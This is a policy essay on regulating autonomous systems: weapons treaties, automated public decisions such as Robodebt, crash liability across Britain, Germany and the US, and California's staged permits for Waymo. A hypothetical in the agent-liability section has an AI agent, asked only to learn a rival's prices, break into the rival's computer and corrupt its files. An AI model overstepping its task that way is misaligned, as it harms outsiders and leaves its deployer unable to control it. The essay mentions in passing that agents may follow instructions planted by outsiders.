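The existing laws of war apply to autonomous weapons, and many states must check whether any new weapon would break them. Countries have not agreed on rules specifically for autonomy, though they have discussed them for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 members that restricts mines and blinding lasers.

The main proposals would ban only some autonomous weapons. The coalition Stop Killer Robots wants to prohibit those that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict the rest. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants much the same. A ship's missile defences could remain lawful under these proposals, and the Pentagon also treats weapons that shoot at missiles more leniently, so it agrees with supporters of a ban on more than the diplomacy suggests. The difficult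 cases lie in between, such as a weapon that targets tanks, which are objects, but kills the crews inside.

In October 2026, 163 states backed a resolution in a UN General Assembly committee calling for negotiations. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026) names the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea as the five that voted against it. But the convention works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. Its review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty.

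UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement on autonomous weapons by the end of 2026. Members instead gave a group of government experts two years to develop an "instrument" and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement, but activists blamed Russia and the United States for the weaker text.

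Most states could write a treaty without the countries that objected. Chesterman thinks a ban without the advanced military powers would be "posturing at best". That may be too harsh, because an incomplete ban can still protect the people living where it applies. Many countries have banned anti-personnel mines under a 1997 treaty, even though many military powers still use them.

### When software exercises public power

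A public agency must decide for reasons the law recognises and under powers the law gives it. It may not let a claimant's name affect their benefits, for example, whereas a private company may hire someone because his name is Jared. A citizen can therefore object to how an agency reached a decision even if the outcome was correct.

Section 35a of Germany's administrative procedure act lets an authority make a decision entirely by machine only where a law provides for it and the authority has no discretion, meaning the law leaves the official no choice. If a law allowed it, a program could apply a rule that gives every household below a certain income a fixed payment. But where an office "may" waive a fee in cases of hardship, a person has to decide whether to waive it.

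Section 35a requires a law to authorise automation, so an agency or its software supplier cannot automate public power on its own initiative. Its restriction on automating discretionary decisions keeps a person involved where someone's circumstances call for judgement. Neither condition depends on how accurate the software is, which makes section 35a a rare example of a rule that applies however capable the machine becomes. But a legislature that wants to automate hardship waivers can replace "may" with a formula, and a person whose hardship does not fit the formula then gets neither a waiver nor an official's judgement.

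Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how automation can fail even where discretion is not the issue. Starting in 2015, the scheme calculated and collected debts from people who had supposedly been overpaid welfare. The program applied its rules systematically, but the rules were incomplete versions of complicated legal provisions. According to Chesterman, about one in five recipients got their debt notices in error.

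The software followed the incomplete rules it was given, and a more advanced model following the same rules would have made the same mistakes. Consistency is normally one of the best arguments for automation, but here it made matters worse. An official who misunderstands the law affects only the cases they handle, while an omission in the code affects every case it applies to.

An error rate of one in five is a practical failure, and better software could have reduced it. But the state was also demanding money it had no legal right to, and a computed figure can look so objective that the recipient has to disprove it. The German restriction on discretion might not have stopped such a scheme, because calculating a debt looks like arithmetic. Requiring a specific law would have given parliament a chance to examine the scheme first, though someone would still have had to check the code against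 the statute.

### If the people affected would choose the machine

Civilians in a besieged town might well prefer autonomous weapons to human soldiers if the weapons killed half as many of them, and they might care little whether a person had deliberated over each shot. It is hard to justify banning the weapons against these civilians' wishes for the sake of their dignity. A supporter of the ban would have to argue that the civilians are wrong about their own dignity, or that the ban protects somebody else.

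Requiring people to take part in killing might protect others besides the immediate victims. A government that can kill without asking any of its citizens to take part may go to war more readily, and the people it attacks next year have no say in the matter. Armies don't ask the people they attack what they would prefer in any case. The objection to machines killing alone is still a reason to restrain governments, but it loses much of its force as a claim on behalf of the victims.

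Popular preference is also an unreliable guide to what machines should do to other people. In the Moral Machine, an online experiment, millions of people decided whom a driverless car with failed brakes should spare. They preferred to save more people and younger people, but also professionals over homeless people and dogs over criminals. One of the researchers concluded that such decisions should not be left completely to the public. In another study, many people approved of cars that would sacrifice a passenger to save several others, but were unlikely to buy one.

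A person's choice to have a machine decide deserves more weight when the case is their own. A benefit claimant who has met a prejudiced or careless official may reasonably prefer a program, and refusing that choice in the name of the claimant's dignity would be patronising. Under EU privacy law, explicit consent is already one ground for a fully automated decision. But the choice is not real if a program's decision comes the same day and an official's takes a year. Consent also does not resolve the legitimacy concern, because a claimant cannot give an agency a power that the legislature gave to an officer.

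### A human decision or an appeal to one?

A right to a human decision requires a person to decide every case. Chesterman thinks this is unrealistic for routine decisions and probably useless, because officials would soon be approving the computer's answers without checking them. The evidence on human supervisors supports this concern. A right of appeal directs human attention to the cases where someone objects. It also gives people a chance to be heard, which is a large part of what they want from a human decision.

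An appeal helps only those who use it. Suppose an agency sends 10,000 debt notices and, as with Robodebt, one in five is wrong. If 30% of the people wrongly billed appeal, and all of them win, 1,400 people still face debts they do not owe. Some will not know they can appeal, and others will assume the computer is right. When an appeal exposes a fault in the program, the agency should have to recheck every notice the fault could have affected. The agency should also have to prove each debt, instead of leaving the recipient to disprove it.

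An appeal can return money, but not a year spent in prison or a life. When a decision can't be reversed, a person has to make it before it takes effect, with enough time and information to reach a different answer from the machine's. Most countries already require judges to be human, and the same reasoning supports requiring a human decision before a weapon attacks people, though not before a ship shoots down a missile.

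The person who hears an appeal also has to know why the machine reached its decision, which may be impossible with some AI systems. Where the law allows for mercy, that person needs the power to depart from the formula, or the appeal will only repeat the calculation.

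## Who answers for harm when no human is in control?

After an injury, somebody has to bear the cost, and the victim usually wants to know who was to blame. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that for some machines there may be nobody who can fairly be blamed. People normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because that person controls the machine and knows roughly what it will do. If the machine changes its behaviour by learning, the maker or operator may be unable to predict what it will do next, and blaming them then seems unfair. Matthias concluded that society must either stop using such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept a "responsibility gap".

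*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) applies this argument to AI agents. An agent is not a legal person, so it cannot be guilty of anything. Its developer cannot predict what it will do for each customer, and its user cannot either, because it may make an error or follow instructions planted by an outsider. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) describes the two extremes of the debate. "Fatalists" think nothing can close the gap, while "deflationists" think existing institutions can cope with it.

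Who answers for harm depends largely on what the law requires a person to foresee. Waymo's driving record is long enough to forecast fairly well how many injury crashes to expect next year, but the company cannot know which cyclist its cars will hit, or when. It can buy insurance based on that forecast, but the forecast isn't enough to convict anyone over a particular collision.

### Paying, punishing and regulating

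Compensation determines who bears the victim's loss, and it does not require blame. Under strict liability, a person or company must pay for certain kinds of harm even after taking all reasonable care. Criminal guilt usually does require blame, such as intent, recklessness or serious carelessness. A regulator can impose a penalty, such as a fine or a suspended permit, on a company that broke the conditions of its permission, without having to find a guilty individual.

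Uber and the car's operator faced different consequences after the Tempe crash. Uber settled with the victim's family within two weeks, and Arizona's governor suspended the company's testing. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging the company. The operator, who had been looking at her phone, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

If the car had been empty, the family could still have claimed compensation and the governor could still have suspended testing, but there would have been no operator to prosecute. So the responsibility gap is mainly a gap in criminal law, and it is a fault only if someone who deserved punishment escaped it. When nobody behaved badly, convicting the nearest person would create another of Elish's moral crumple zones.

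### One collision in three countries

Suppose an empty robotaxi turns across a cycle lane and breaks a cyclist's leg. Including lost wages, the claim is worth 40,000 in the local currency.

In Britain, the cyclist would claim from the robotaxi's insurer. Under the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*, the insurer is liable if an automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, even if the vehicle was only part of the cause. The cyclist does not have to prove that anyone was careless or that the software was faulty. If the cyclist was a quarter to blame, perhaps for riding without lights, the insurer would pay 30,000. (A court needs somebody's fault to weigh against the cyclist's, so the Act treats the vehicle's behaviour as the fault of the insurer.)

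The insurer can then recover the money from anyone else who was liable to the cyclist, such as the manufacturer. If it cannot prove a defect, it bears the cost and presumably raises its premiums. The scheme does not make it easier to find out what went wrong in the software, but it leaves that job to companies that can afford experts, and the cyclist does not have to wait for the answer.

The scheme covers only vehicles that drive themselves, and a vehicle counts as driving itself only if nobody needs to monitor it. *Who Is Liable When A Robotaxi Crashes In Britain?* (2026), by the London law firm Anthony Gold, concludes that the safety drivers in London's robotaxis would appear to take those cars outside the scheme. A cyclist hit by one of them may have to show that the driver was negligent or that the product was defective. If the software swerved too suddenly for any driver to react, the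 claim against the driver fails, and the cyclist is legally worse off than if the car had no safety driver.

Germany needed less new law because it has held the keeper of a motor vehicle (the person or company that runs it) strictly liable for injuries since 1909. ACE (2023), a German motoring club, confirmed that autonomous driving does not change this. The cyclist only has to show that the injury arose from the vehicle's operation, and the keeper's compulsory insurance pays. The keeper can escape liability only through force majeure, such as a freak natural event, though the cyclist's own fault can reduce the payment.

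Germany caps strict liability, and its 2021 reform doubled the limits for autonomous vehicles, to €10 million for all deaths and injuries in one accident. A claim for a broken leg would fall far below the cap, but claims from a crash that injured a busload of people might exceed it, and the victims would then have to prove fault to recover the rest. The draft of the reform analysed by the law firm Taylor Wessing also required the keeper to insure the technical supervisor.

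In most American states, the cyclist would have to sue under general negligence or product liability law. A negligence claim requires proof that somebody, such as the company that maintained the car or released its software, failed to take reasonable care. A product claim requires proof of a defect, which in many states means showing that a safer design was feasible. Few lawyers would take a $40,000 claim if hiring experts to examine the software cost $150,000. A court could make such cases cheaper by asking instead whether a careful human driver would have avoided the collision. The cyclist's own mistakes can also matter far more than in Britain. In Virginia and North Carolina, a victim who was even slightly at fault can lose the whole claim.

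| | Britain | Germany | A typical US state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays the cyclist | The vehicle's insurer | The keeper, through compulsory insurance | Whoever the cyclist proves liable, or that company's insurer |
| What the cyclist must prove | The car was driving itself and helped cause the accident | The injury arose from the vehicle's operation | Negligence or a defect, and that it caused the injury |
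| Who holds the data | Mostly the company; its duty to share with insurers is undecided | The keeper, who must supply what a claim requires | The company, until a court orders disclosure |

An American robotaxi company may well settle a clear case quickly to avoid publicity and a jury. But a victim who relies on that is in a much weaker position than one with a legal right to payment.

### Who controls the log?

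An injured person's insurance claim can depend on whether the car was driving itself. *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*, a British government call for evidence from December 2025, explains that someone in the driver's seat can claim for their own injuries from the insurer if the system was on and caused the crash. If it was off, they were driving, and an ordinary motor policy will not cover their injuries unless they bought additional insurance.

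The car's log should show whether the system or a person was driving. Under the UN rules, it is likely to record when the system starts and stops driving, when a person brakes or steers, and when the car detects a collision. After a crash, the car would also have to store data from its sensors. The rules did not set how long these records must be kept, so the British government is considering 39 months. That covers the three years an injured person normally has to bring a claim, plus three months to retrieve the data.

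The government has accepted that companies should disclose data when insurers need it to decide claims fairly, but has not yet required them to. Manufacturers worry about trade secrets and want disclosure to be proportionate. Those concerns may justify withholding the code, but they hardly justify withholding a line of text that shows who was driving. *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*, from the technology trade association techUK, expected the next consultation around the turn of the year.

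### Immunity for the person in the driver's seat

The log matters even more when someone could face prosecution. Suppose the British car is privately owned, and its owner is in the driver's seat reading while it drives itself, as the law allows. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the owner is a "user-in-charge" and commits no offence arising from the way the car drives, such as speeding or running a red light.

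The immunity ends if the car asks the user to take over and the time allowed runs out. It does not cover unpaid tolls or a badly parked car that the user chose to leave, and it does not protect someone who tampered with the car to make it drive itself where it should not. Under the Act, if the car hands over control in the middle of an emergency and the user then drives as well as a careful and competent driver could, the user is not guilty of an offence that results from what the car did earlier.

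To rely on the immunity, the user must prove that they were the user-in-charge at the time and, usually, that the takeover period had not ended. An innocent user may therefore need a record that somebody else controls. The government's proposals on data focus on insurance claims, but a defendant needs at least as strong a right to that record as an insurer does.

If a self-driving car does something that would be an offence by a human driver, British regulators will treat it as a "traffic infraction" and can impose civil sanctions on the company behind the car. Managers who hide safety information from the authorities can also face prosecution, with heavier penalties if someone dies or is seriously injured. Criminal liability therefore falls on people who did something wrong rather than on whoever was in the car.

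German law gives less protection to the person in the driver's seat. According to ACE, someone who switches on a level 3 system still counts as the driver. Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages (2026), the German parliament's research service, lists the driver's liability as based on fault, unlike the keeper's. ACE also asked who answers for an offence that an autonomous car commits by itself, since German law expects the offender to be a natural person.

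### Europe's new product law

The British insurer and the American cyclist both find it hard to prove a defect. The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes this easier. It counts software as a product, whether downloaded or used online, and treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect, and the manufacturer pays for the resulting harm whether or not it was careless.

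The directive's preamble addresses Matthias's problem almost directly. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. It cannot avoid liability by showing that a defect arose after the sale if the defect came from software it still controls, including updates. Its liability also stays the same if a hacker exploited a weakness that made the product defective.

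The rules on evidence may matter most. If the cyclist's claim looks plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence and to present it in an understandable form. The court then presumes a defect in any of these cases:

- The manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence.
- The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm.
- The product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

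If the case is still too complex to prove, the cyclist only has to show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

One defence could reopen part of the responsibility gap. A manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that the most advanced knowledge available could not have revealed the defect. A developer might argue that nobody could have discovered that its neural network would misread a particular bicycle. A court could answer that everyone knew such networks sometimes misread objects, so the defect was discoverable even if the specific error was not. Member states may abolish the defence for certain types of product, and driverless cars would be a good candidate.

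The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Older products stay under the 1985 rules unless somebody substantially modifies them, which a software update can do. National parliaments must also pass laws to give the directive effect. Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* found in June that only Hungary had done so, while ten other countries had published drafts. Five days before the deadline, Ireland had not published a draft, though its government had indicated that it would be on time (Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026)). Victims in a country that misses the deadline will have trouble relying on the new rules, because a private person generally cannot enforce a directive against a private company.

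Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury, damage to property not used exclusively for business, and loss of data not used professionally. Discrimination, breaches of privacy and purely financial losses do not count by themselves. In 2022, the EU proposed a separate AI liability directive to help people whose claims depend on fault, including claims against the business that used an AI system. The European Commission withdrew it in the second half of 2025, during a push to reduce regulation. *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (Micallef Grimaud, 2026) explains that national law has to deal with whatever EU law leaves out. A person injured by a defective medical AI therefore gets the new help with evidence, but a person unfairly refused a loan by an AI does not.

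Britain may follow the EU on product liability. The Law Commission's *Product liability*, a consultation open until 14 January 2027, proposes to cover software and AI and to presume a defect where evidence is exceptionally hard to obtain. The commission expects to make its final recommendations in late 2027, so British insurers will have to rely on the existing law for some time.

### The Florida verdict against Tesla

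On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through the Florida Keys with Autopilot, a level 2 system, switched on. He bent down to look for his phone. The car went through a stop sign at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

In August 2025 a federal jury put the victims' losses at about $129 million and held Tesla 33% responsible, making its share about $43 million. According to 凤凰网科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026), a Chinese report based on the American site Electrek, the jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim.

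Tesla has appealed, blaming McGee's recklessness and denying that a defect caused the crash (Curley (2026), in *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, 9 November). The victims' side replies that the jury heard enough evidence to conclude that the car was defective and that McGee was misled about Autopilot's safety (Curley (2026), in *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). Three state attorneys general support Tesla and want the court to overturn the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, which would be about $129 million if the court counted only Tesla's share of the compensation.

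This jury did not accept that a driver's duty to watch the road relieves the manufacturer of all responsibility, though one verdict under appeal cannot establish how American juries will divide blame. The verdict should worry carmakers that favour "level 2+" systems because those systems leave liability with the driver. It also differs from Elish's moral crumple zone, although McGee still bore two thirds of the blame. A manufacturer would have even more trouble shifting blame to an occupant it had told to stop watching.

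Business groups say the $243 million verdict against Tesla could stifle innovation (Kang, 2026, *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say*). Lawyers for injured people say liability encourages companies to make safer products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*). Both can be right, depending on the size of the awards. Waymo has 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over the same distance. If everyone paid the same amount for every injury crash, Waymo would pay less than a fifth as much as human drivers, so full liability would reward it for being safer. That advantage would disappear if courts awarded 5.6 times as much against a company as against an ordinary driver. Normal compensation is therefore no obstacle to a safe machine, but very large punitive awards could be, unless courts reserve them for companies that behaved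 badly.

### When an AI agent does the damage

Suppose a shop employee asks an AI agent to find out a rival's prices, and the agent breaks into the rival's computer and corrupts its files. The shop deployed the agent, and another company developed the model.

Hacking offences generally require someone to have intended the intrusion or known about it. If the employee only wanted a list of prices, and the developer had tried to prevent break-ins, perhaps nobody committed a crime. The employee would be guilty if they had told the agent to get the prices by breaking in.

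The rival still has damaged files, and the EU's directive will not help it because it is a business. It would have to prove that the shop or the developer was negligent. English law has the same general rules. SCL's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce launches consultation on liability for AI harms* describes a draft statement on how they apply to AI, covering negligence, defective products, professional advice and false statements by chatbots. Clarifying these rules is useful, but the victim of an unpredictable agent would still have to prove that someone was careless.

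A rule modelled on German keeper liability would make the deployer strictly liable to outsiders and let it recover from the developer if the fault lay in the model. The reason for starting with the deployer is that it chose the task and the tools and gains from the work. The objection is that a small shop cannot judge a model's safety, while the developer, which can, might exclude its own liability in the contract. A legislature could deal with that by making both liable to the victim and forbidding the developer to exclude its liability by contract.

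Strict liability does little for victims if the deployer cannot pay, which is the usual argument for compulsory insurance. Britain and Germany require it for cars, and California makes a company show that it can pay $5 million before it tests or deploys an autonomous vehicle. Insurers may also charge more for dangerous practices, such as giving an agent access to a payment system with no spending limit.

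Extending compulsory insurance to agents would be much harder. Insurers have a century of crash records but little data on the damage agents cause. An agent, unlike a car with a number plate, may leave no trace of who sent it. A fault in one popular model could also cause thousands of claims on the same day, which insurers try to avoid. Requiring cover that nobody would sell would amount to a ban. Lawmakers would do better to begin with agents that can move money or change other people's systems, and to cap the compulsory cover at a level insurers can offer.

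### Should an agent be a legal person?

Another proposal is to make the agent itself liable. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider giving the most sophisticated robots a special legal status as "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. More than 150 experts signed an open letter against the idea the following year, and the EU has not adopted it.

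Supporters can point to companies, which are legal persons although they have no minds. A company can own property, sign contracts and lose a lawsuit. If an agent could do the same, the rival in the example could sue the agent alone, without having to work out whether the shop or the developer was at fault.

But a company usually has assets and directors whom a court can disqualify or imprison, while an agent has only what someone gives it. If the shop's agent held £10,000 and caused £1 million of damage, the victims would recover 1% of their losses, and the people who profited from the agent would keep the rest of their money. Businesses would have a reason to give their riskiest work to the agents with the smallest funds. The law could require each agent to hold enough money or insurance, but insurance can protect victims without making the agent a legal person.

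Punishing an agent would also achieve little, because a developer can retrain or delete it, and a regulator can order this without a trial. Deciding whether some future AI might deserve rights for its own sake would not settle who should pay for the rival's files.

### Must liability come before permission?

Britain made insurers liable for crashes caused by driverless cars in 2018, years before it had any on its roads. American states let robotaxis operate under general law, and the truck bill in Congress does not deal with liability. Waymo's 271 million miles of driving show that a special liability statute is not always necessary. But Waymo runs its own cars with its own software, so a victim knows whom to sue, and the company can afford to pay. It would be much less clear whom to sue if a small operator ran one company's software in another company's vehicles.

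Some rules should still be in place before the cars are permitted. Victims need an identifiable party who can pay. The company has to keep its data from the first journey onward, because logs deleted before a law requires them cannot be recovered. A person in the driver's seat needs to know, before looking away from the road, whether they could be prosecuted for what the car does. Rules for dividing the cost among insurers, manufacturers and software suppliers can wait. Those companies can negotiate contracts and sue one another, and delaying a safe car until they agree would leave more people injured.

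Businesses started using AI agents without waiting for legal permission, so liability rules can only come afterward. This makes it more urgent to identify who must pay when an agent harms an outsider, because a statute passed next year will probably not cover damage done today.

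## What must exist before permission is given, and how can it be withdrawn?

A permit must limit what a machine may do until there is evidence that it can safely do more, whereas a liability rule settles who pays after the machine has hurt somebody. Under staged permission, a regulator starts with narrow conditions, widens them as evidence accumulates and narrows them again if something goes wrong. California has now done all of this with Waymo's robotaxis, and its experience shows which parts of such a system matter and what happens when one is missing.

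### Getting a permit

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules for autonomous vehicles on 28 April 2026. A company must test its vehicles with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply to deploy them commercially. Each testing phase requires 50,000 miles for light vehicles or 500,000 for heavy trucks, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The company must also prepare a safety case covering the hardware, the software and its own operations. A robotaxi company needs separate approval from the state's Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) to charge passengers. The new rules don't change that requirement, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

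The mileage requirement proves very little by itself. By Waymo's figures, average human drivers in its cities have an injury crash about every 265,000 miles. A car five times as dangerous would still have about a 39% chance of completing 50,000 miles without one. The requirement can rule out the worst systems, but the remaining evidence of safety has to come from the safety case. The state needs officials who can find the weak points in that case, because otherwise it would be accepting the company's own opinion of its car.

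### Finding out what happens on the road

Crash reports miss many warning signs. In April 2026, six Waymo cars drove into closed construction zones on freeways around Phoenix. *Waymo merges back onto Phoenix freeways after software fix* reports that, at the time of the recall that followed, federal data showed only four incidents involving Waymo cars on or near the area's freeways, none of them in a construction zone. Scripps News' *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* reports that a CNN analysis in June found hundreds of incidents in which robotaxis allegedly made dangerous manoeuvres. Waymo replied that these were largely isolated.

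California's new rules require companies to report more than crashes. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing for legislators, explains that the DMV had learned of stalled cars only from social media and the news. Companies must now report how long a stalled car blocked a lane, whether it obstructed an emergency vehicle and whether several cars stalled at once. They must also report system failures, total mileage and, during tests, hard braking.

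Even this list does not clearly cover the mistake that later got Waymo banned from freeways, which was driving through a closed construction zone. A car can do this without crashing, stalling or braking hard, and its software may register no failure. A regulator could cover such mistakes by requiring a report whenever a car enters a road that the authorities have closed.

The regulator also needs to be able to get the car's recorded data without relying on the company's version of events. In October 2023, a hit-and-run driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi stopped, then dragged the pedestrian 20 feet. Cruise faced claims that when it showed officials video of the crash, it paused the video before the dragging.

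The recording has to begin well before the impact. In 2021 small rounding errors shut down the driving system of a test car from another company, Pony.ai, and the car hit a street sign within 2.5 seconds. If the log had shown only whether the system was on at impact, investigators would have wrongly ruled out the software as the cause.

### Reaching a car with nobody in it

On 20 December 2025 a power cut knocked out traffic signals in San Francisco, and Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes. Mayor Daniel Lurie finally contacted Waymo's chief executive personally.

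Remote staff who cope on an ordinary day may be overwhelmed when every car needs help at once. Suppose 20 remote staff look after 800 cars and need three minutes to free each stuck car. If a power cut stops the whole fleet, the last car will be stuck for two hours. Rules for remote staff therefore have to cover how many are available when the whole fleet stops, as well as how competent they are.

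California's rules deal mainly with competence. Remote assistants need training, a driving licence and the ability to immobilise the car. A foreign licence counts, so they can work outside the United States. Remote drivers of heavy trucks may drive for at most 11 hours in a 14-hour shift. Remote drivers of other vehicles have no such limit, although taxi drivers do.

Since July 2026 companies have had to answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds. Local officials can order a fleet out of an area electronically, and the company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave. Both deadlines apply only to the company's response, so a disabled car may still block the street. On 4 July, disabled Waymos were probably partly to blame for huge traffic jams in San Francisco, according to SFist's *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (2026). The city's mayor,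 Daniel Lurie, asked the state for further rules on large events and emergencies. Land Line reports that NHTSA also complained to developers that month about cars that impeded emergency crews.

Police often direct traffic in ways that a phone line can't replace, such as waving a driver through a junction or using patrol cars to hold back the traffic behind them. One Waymo followed an officer's directions until something briefly hid the officer from view, and then had a collision, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The car has to respond to such signals within seconds, so a developer has to show that it can before the car drives without a human.

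The April rules also let police issue a notice to the company when its car breaks a traffic law. The company must pass the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer thought the driving dangerous. The rules set no penalty. Koopman, the safety researcher, told ABC7 News (*Driverless cars can now get citations*) that a fine of several hundred dollars means little to a big company anyway, and that what matters is what happens next. The more serious weakness is that police don't have to send the DMV a copy, so the department depends on each company to report its own offences. The state could fix this by having the police file the notices directly.

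### Restricting part of a service

A regulator that can only suspend or revoke a permit has a strong reason to delay acting. California's DMV was in this position under its 2018 rules. In August 2023, Cruise's cars blocked emergency crews, froze at junctions and collided with a fire engine. The DMV did not want to shut the company down, so it negotiated a voluntary 50% cut in the fleet. After the dragging incident that October, it took away Cruise's driverless permits, and Cruise never got them back.

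The DMV can now limit a fleet's size and speed, and where, when and in what weather it operates. It can also require a person on board. A company that wants a restriction lifted has to submit data showing how it has dealt with the problem.

### A year on the freeways

Waymo had permission to use California's freeways about 20 months before it carried the public on them. In March 2024 the CPUC approved driving at up to 65 miles per hour in parts of Los Angeles and the Bay Area. The Verge's *California gives Waymo the green light to expand robotaxi operations* reports that the commission refused Los Angeles's request for hearings on disputed facts, because it thought the city had not identified any that mattered. Freeway rides began on 12 November 2025 in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix, at first for selected riders (Insurance Journal's *Waymo Launches Driverless Robotaxis on California,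 Arizona Freeways in First for US* (2025)). The California service therefore started before the DMV required 50,000 test miles and a safety case.

The first known incursions happened in Phoenix. On 11 April 2026, one car drove past signs closing a ramp, and five more did so on 19 April. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a safety committee at Waymo restricted freeway driving until the company improved how its cars handled closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. The software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo paused freeway driving again.

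In June Waymo recalled all 3,871 of its cars that could drive on freeways without a human. The recall required only a software update, because Waymo owns the cars. The first filing, which NHTSA received on 17 June, gave little detail about the promised improvements. The amended version of 2 July describes software that recognises construction zones better, gives them more weight and slows the car inside them. Waymo began resuming freeway driving on 25 June and started carrying passengers on freeways again on 29 July, beginning in Phoenix.

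On 14 August, CPUC (2026) approved Waymo's plans for a wider area. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) reports that the company expanded across Sacramento, the Bay Area and San Diego that month. Waymo added freeway rides in Austin in September.

On 5 November three Waymos entered a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) describes video of an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down. On 11 November, one day short of a year after the freeway service began, the DMV called Waymo's driverless cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" and changed the company's permit to bar them from every freeway in the state.

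The order has no end date. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations, and the DMV will then decide whether they may return to freeways. Waymo also stopped freeway rides in other states but kept testing on freeways with people behind the wheel (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). On 19 November, Waymo filed two more recalls. It had already fixed how its cars respond to officers directing traffic but did not yet have a remedy for closed freeway lanes.

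The DMV has not said how much evidence would be enough. If it wanted to be 95% confident that a car would wrongly enter fewer than one construction zone in 1,000, Waymo would have to show about 3,000 encounters without a mistake. Test drives with a person at the wheel could supply these encounters, if the company counted every time that person had to step in.

### Was permission given too early?

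On one reading, this is how staged permission should work. The DMV acted within six days of the November incidents, before anyone was hurt, and restricted only the part of the service that had failed. Waymo kept providing more than half a million rides a week on city streets, where it has a much better crash record than human drivers. Its crash rate per mile is still falling, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*. Koopman welcomed the ban and called it "more of a firm hand than we've seen before", according to WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026).

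On the other reading, the cars should not have been carrying passengers on freeways at all. Any freeway driver has to handle roadworks. The people in most danger were construction workers, who had not agreed to take part in a trial. At least 16 cars entered closed zones in 2026 without injuring anyone, but with so few cases, the chance of an injury each time could still have been one in six.

The return in July is harder to defend than the original launch. Without real traffic, engineers might not have discovered that a car would drive between cones to avoid something else. By July they knew about the problem, and Waymo decided that its fix was good enough, since federal law does not require NHTSA to approve a recall remedy before the company uses it. The fix failed in a little over three months. Waymo's fix for a school bus problem may also have failed. The company recalled about 3,000 cars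 in December 2025 because they had passed school buses with flashing red lights, and NHTSA is now investigating further violations, most of which happened after Waymo said it had deployed the remedy.

A company that has just fixed a fault is a poor judge of whether the fix works, because it wants to resume service. The November order gives that decision to the DMV. If the DMV had held that power in May, it would probably have asked for more proof before the cars returned, though it might still have missed the remaining fault.

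### Sandboxes and expiry dates

Some regulators waive particular rules for a trial in a regulatory sandbox instead of issuing a permit. Utah did this for AI prescriptions. Britain's financial regulator opened one of the best-known sandboxes in 2016. About three quarters of the first group of companies completed their tests, and about 90% of those then moved towards a wider launch. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements later found that companies raised about 15% more capital in the two years after entering the sandbox.

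Those results show that sandboxes help companies, but researchers have measured much less whether sandboxes protect customers. Investors may simply like a company that a regulator has admitted. A sandbox tests safety only if officials decide in advance what result would end the trial. Utah did this better for the acne app than for prescription renewals.

A sandbox should not suspend the rights of people who get hurt. Under the EU's AI Act, a company that follows its sandbox plan and the authority's guidance in good faith avoids administrative fines, but it still has to compensate anyone it injures.

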